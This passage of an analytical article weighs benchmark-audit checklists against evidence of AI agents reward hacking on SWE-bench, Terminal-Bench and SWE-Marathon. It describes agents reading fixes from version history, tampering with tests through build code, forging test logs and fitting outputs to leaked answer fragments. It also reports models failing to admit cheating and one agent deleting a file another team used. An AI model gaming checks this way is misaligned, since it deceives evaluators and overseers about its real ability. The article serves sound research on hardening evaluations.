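| SWE-bench Pro | No exploit check listed | Fixes readable in the version history | Major issues flagged in 85 of 731 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Automated checks, human and model-assisted review, exploit testing | Blind attackers broke 13 of 89 tasks | 28 of 89 tasks needed repair |
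| SWE-Marathon | Automated checks, trial runs, exploit search, human approval | None that earned credit in 1,300 runs | 15 of 28 passing submissions rejected by TestJack |

The counts depend on who looked and how hard, so they can't rank the benchmarks.

### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI paid professional developers to screen SWE-bench tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a conservatively filtered subset. OpenAI dropped the subset in 2026, after finding serious faults in many tasks and signs that models had memorised some solutions.

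The 2024 reviewers missed many unfair tests despite looking for them, although OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard the second time. Reviewing the tests could not have prevented models from memorising the fixes, because the fixes were already public on GitHub.

Neither reason for dropping the benchmark was an exploit. The version-history leak and the forged test log were found separately, and the 2024 screening was mainly about fairness. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well people find exploits when they look for them.

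### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a more informative case because its developers tested for exploits. Users still filed more than 50 open reports of task defects within months of its release. Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with trajectories and an audit by AI agents, and the maintainers repaired 28 tasks. An earlier audit by the AI company Z.ai had flagged 11 of the 28, and 14 were new.

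| Kind of defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and verifier disagree | 16 | The tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this |
| Drift | 12 | A software package or website that the task relied on changed after release |
| Environment | 8 | The reference solution reached the memory or disk limit |

The numbers add up to 36 because some tasks had more than one defect. There is no category for exploits, and most of the defects made scores too low. After the repairs, pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. The average pass rate across the 28 rose from about 35% to 48%. The largest gains were on tasks where agents had often produced valid solutions that the old verifier rejected.

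The main exception is a document-formatting task. A faulty build had left its verifier without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired verifier rejects. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. Buchanan and colleagues classify this defect as drift, so the task may have worked properly at release.

The 28 repairs are therefore poor evidence that the exploit testing failed. The 13 tasks that blind attackers broke and BenchJack's exploit, which passed nearly every task, are better evidence. Testing tasks one at a time can miss a flaw they all share.

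*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* states that version 2.1 contains fewer unknown reward hacks because of the 28 revisions. That may be true, but few of the revisions addressed exploits, and some could have opened new loopholes. Where the instruction and the test disagreed, Z.ai usually rewrote the instruction, while the revisions in version 2.1 more often relaxed the test. Relaxing the test avoids giving away part of the solution, but the looser test then needs to be attacked again to check for new exploits.

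Buchanan and colleagues also tried their audit on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a benchmark that was still in development. The AI agents flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers, who checked all 34, confirmed 12 of the 14. The reviewers also found defects that the agents had missed, including two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. One of these bugs made the grader run the submitted program twice. The reviewers don't report testing for exploits, so these results are evidence about validity defects in general.

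### SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon consists of 20 programming projects that take agents hours, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language. The developers accepted a task only if the reference solution passed and a null agent failed. They also ran a few trial attempts on each task and read the logs, and they told another agent to cheat by finding ways past the verifier. They found and patched 12 exploits this way before release.

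Desai and colleagues then ran 13 combinations of agent and model on every task, five times each, for 1,300 runs. A judging model read each trajectory together with the submitted work and the verifier's output. In 13.8% of runs the agent did something that looked like an attempt to cheat, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass, but none of those submissions earned credit.

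In one Kubernetes run, the agent decided that doing the task honestly was infeasible and tried to tamper with the tests. The harness restored the original test files before grading, but it then built the project, and the agent's build code could change the restored files. SWE-bench has a similar weakness, but SWE-Marathon's additional checks on the tests and build tools caught the attempt.

This is the most encouraging result of the four, because agents did try to cheat and failed. It has several limits:

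- The judge could recognise only exploits that left evidence in the trajectory or triggered one of the verifier's checks. An exploit that did neither would look like an honest pass.
- Even if the judge missed nothing, 132 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The bypasses also came from only ten tasks, so they are not 132 independent trials.
- The agents had no instruction to cheat, and BenchJack's ten audits did not include SWE-Marathon. An informed attacker might do better.

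TestJack's rejections suggest that the verifiers may be better at stopping deliberate cheating than at checking every requirement.

Some of the 132 attempted bypasses might have succeeded without the pre-release work. Nobody knows how many, because Desai and colleagues did not score the same submissions with the unpatched verifiers.

### Matching later exploits to checklist items

If the checklists are useful, their items should point to exploits like these. The matches below are hindsight judgements based on the items' wording. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist dates from July 2025 and the Agent-Eval Checklist from May 2026.

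| Exploit | Closest item | Did the item exist before the benchmark's release? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading fixes in SWE-bench Verified's version history | Agentic Benchmark Checklist: agent isolated from the correct answers | No |
| Reading fixes in SWE-bench Pro's version history | Agentic Benchmark Checklist: agent isolated from the correct answers | Yes, by about two months |
| Forging SWE-bench Verified's test log | Agent-Eval Checklist: evaluation code outside the agent's container | No; it appeared in the same paper as the exploit |
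| Replacing programs in Terminal-Bench 2.0's container | Agent-Eval Checklist: evaluation code outside the agent's container | No |
| Drawing favourable random numbers on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | None by name | No item to date |
| Fitting an output to part of the answer on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agentic Benchmark Checklist: agent isolated from the correct answers, read broadly | Yes |

In the last case, the instruction gave away the first six characters of the correct answer. Instead of doing the intended calculation, the agent invented a constant that produced a result starting with those characters. A reviewer looking for answer files would have missed this leak.

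The Agent-Eval Checklist matches two exploits well, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Wang and colleagues wrote its items after studying flaws of this kind, so a good match was almost guaranteed. Someone who read the relevant item literally would still miss the flaw in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Pro is a fairer test because Scale AI introduced it in September 2025, two months after the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which already included the relevant item. In November, NIST described how SWE-bench leaked fixes through its version history. Yet the runs of SWE-bench Pro version 1.0 that Luo's team audited in 2026 still had the same leak. Publishing a warning about one benchmark evidently doesn't ensure that the maintainers of a similar one will remove the fault from every copy in use.

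Reviewers can also miss a flaw when the checklist has an item that covers it. Zhu's team applied the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to SWE-bench Verified and gave the benchmark full marks for task validity, including for keeping agents away from the answers, even though the fixes were in the version history. A more specific question, such as whether the agent can read any version of the code later than the task's starting point, would have been harder to answer wrongly, but it is hard to think of that question before somebody has reported the leak.

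### One flaw, very different violation rates

The audit by Luo and colleagues shows how much models can differ in their use of a flaw. They examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. A program first searched each trajectory for warning signs, such as commands that read the version history. A judging model then decided whether the agent had earned the pass, and a second model argued against that decision. If they disagreed, a third model settled the case.

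To check the automated labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trajectories. They agreed on 34 when deciding only whether the pass was earned, and on 31 when they also had to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes. The automated labels matched theirs on all 31. This suggests the automated labels are reliable in clear cases, but provides little evidence of their accuracy where the researchers disagreed.

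The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt on it was one.

| Model | Passed tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
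| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

Most of the rise and fall came from agents reading solutions in the version history. On the same tasks, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had a violation rate more than 30 times that of GPT-5.1 Codex. Someone who had reviewed only GPT-5.1 Codex's trajectories might have dismissed the leak as minor.

Luo and colleagues present these figures as descriptions of particular runs, not as properties of the models. They did not standardise access to the version history or the internet, so a change in the set-up may explain part of the recent fall. Other details also affect the comparison:

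- Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and the other models had one, which gave it more chances to commit a violation.
- The Anthropic and OpenAI models ran in different harnesses on different samples of tasks, so comparisons between the two companies are unsafe.
- GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 of their tasks. The sample may therefore consist of tasks that both had already passed.
- Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5. On the 36 tasks that both passed and Luo's team compared, Fable 5 had violations on 24, or 67%. The smaller set of tasks therefore explains only a little of the drop to 11%.

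Violations can reverse a ranking. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks (74%), well ahead of Fable 5.1, which passed 36 (51%). Excluding passes that involved violations, Fable 5 passed 13 (19%) and Fable 5.1 passed 32 (46%). The 19% probably understates Fable 5's ability, since it might have solved some of the excluded tasks honestly without access to the fixes, but the raw scores are still misleading about which model solved more tasks itself.

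Removing the version history would still leave agents other ways to find the answers. Luo and colleagues cite an audit in which Cursor, a maker of programming tools, examined 731 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor found that agents looked up the original project's fix in 57% of them and searched the version history in only 9%.

Luo's team reported results that damage SWE-bench Pro's reputation, even though they work at Scale AI, the company that made the benchmark.

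A sound benchmark can also become unsound through drift, even if models stay the same. Models used as judges are not good at spotting drift. In Buchanan's study, pairs of cheaper models agreed only weakly on which tasks had drifted (Cohen's kappa of 0.21 to 0.41). Buchanan and colleagues therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution, which should fail if a change has broken the task. Maintainers could rerun the null agent at the same time, because the reference solution may still pass after a change that makes a verifier too lenient.

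### Do better-behaved models make checklists less necessary?

GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed violations on SWE-bench Pro, though earlier models had exploited the benchmark heavily. Closing every loophole may seem less urgent if developers can train models not to cheat.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, offers some support for this view. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from those two companies. Exploits may barely affect the benchmark scores of such models.

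But benchmarks are used to compare models, and the rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan's rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose two models can each solve half of a benchmark's tasks honestly, every task has an exploit that always works, and cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would score 50.4%, and one that cheats in 62.8% would score 81.4%. Exploitable flaws can therefore make a benchmark's ranking unfair to the models that cheat less.

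Gray Swan's rates also can't substitute for rates on a particular benchmark, because its definition of cheating covers more than earning undeserved credit. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

The same model can behave very differently from one test to another. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a bypass in 0.5% of its SWE-Marathon runs and had violations on 24% of the matched tasks it passed on SWE-bench Pro. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates use different definitions and denominators, but the opportunities to cheat in each test probably affect them too.

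Newer models do not always behave better. Fable 5 had a far higher violation rate than the older Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's explanation that training methods, along with capability, strongly affect cheating. Developers can therefore reduce cheating, but a change in training could bring it back, and benchmark designers have no control over either.

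*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid varied what agents saw, so the results are direct evidence that exposure causes cheating. A low cheating rate among agents tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how often they cheat on benchmarks where agents work in teams.

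Lenient verifiers and unclear instructions need fixing however well models behave. Most of the Terminal-Bench repairs would have been necessary even if no model had ever cheated. Better-behaved models are a good reason to spend less time on obscure exploits, but not to skip the checks on isolation, leaked answers and null agents.

### How far trajectory review can replace a checklist

Designers could instead wait until after release and look for exploits in trajectories. This was useful in Luo's work, where reading trajectories revealed how heavily some models relied on the version history. However, it can be difficult to find the cheating and trace it to a fault in the benchmark.

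In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced HackBench, a benchmark from Meta that tests whether AI research agents can locate hacks. They conclude that current agents cannot do this well enough. A designer can do little to fix a benchmark if the reviewer suspects cheating but cannot say where it happened. Still, a review process built for the purpose, such as the one Luo's team used, may locate hacks better than general research agents do.

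*BenchShield* found that ordinary run records almost never show whether an attempted exploit affected the score. An agent may tamper with a file that the verifier never reads, or the verifier may reject the result. To tell these failed attempts apart from successful cheating, the harness has to log what the verifier reads and how it reaches its verdict. This logging is easiest to set up before the runs.

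Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

By contrast, in one example from the Meta paper, a reviewer found a flaw by reading the benchmark itself. The researchers had an AI agent design benchmarks and a judging model review them. In one draft, supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes that gave away the correct verdicts. The judging model identified the notes and connected them to the near-perfect scores of simple baselines, so the designer learned which files to fix before anyone relied on the scores. This single example was chosen for illustration and doesn't show how often such reviews succeed.

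### Why these cases cannot establish cause

SWE-Marathon had the most thorough exploit checks of the four benchmarks and the best later record against cheating. With no control group, the available results don't separate the effect of the checks from other possible causes. The benchmark's developers may have written more secure verifiers from the start because they cared about cheating, and they also added defences that operate during and after each run.

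The cases are also not controlled tests of a checklist. SWE-bench Verified is older than both checklists, and SWE-Marathon's developers used their own procedure. CVE-Bench's developers did apply a checklist, but there was no comparison group.

Scrutiny can also make a better benchmark look worse, because well-reviewed benchmarks tend to be prominent and prominent benchmarks attract more audits. Suppose two benchmarks each start with 20 flaws, and a review removes half of them from one. If the reviewed benchmark becomes popular, later audits might find 80% of its remaining flaws, or eight. If almost nobody examines the other, audits might find only 10% of its flaws, or two. The reviewed benchmark would then have four times as many reported flaws, even though review left it with half as many as the other.

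A comparison within one benchmark would avoid much of this problem. SWE-Marathon's developers could score the 132 recorded bypasses with the verifiers used before the 12 patches. If some bypasses earned credit, the patches prevented at least those passes. This would test the patches, but not whether a checklist had helped anyone find the faults.

To test the checklist, a benchmark team could randomly split its candidate tasks in half. One group of reviewers would use the checklist on the first half. A different group would spend the same amount of time reviewing the second half without it, since anyone who had used the checklist would remember its questions. The team would repair whatever faults the reviewers found, then have the same attackers try every task. Repairing a fault in a shared harness would protect both halves, so to study those faults, researchers would have to randomise whole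 benchmarks, which would take far more teams.
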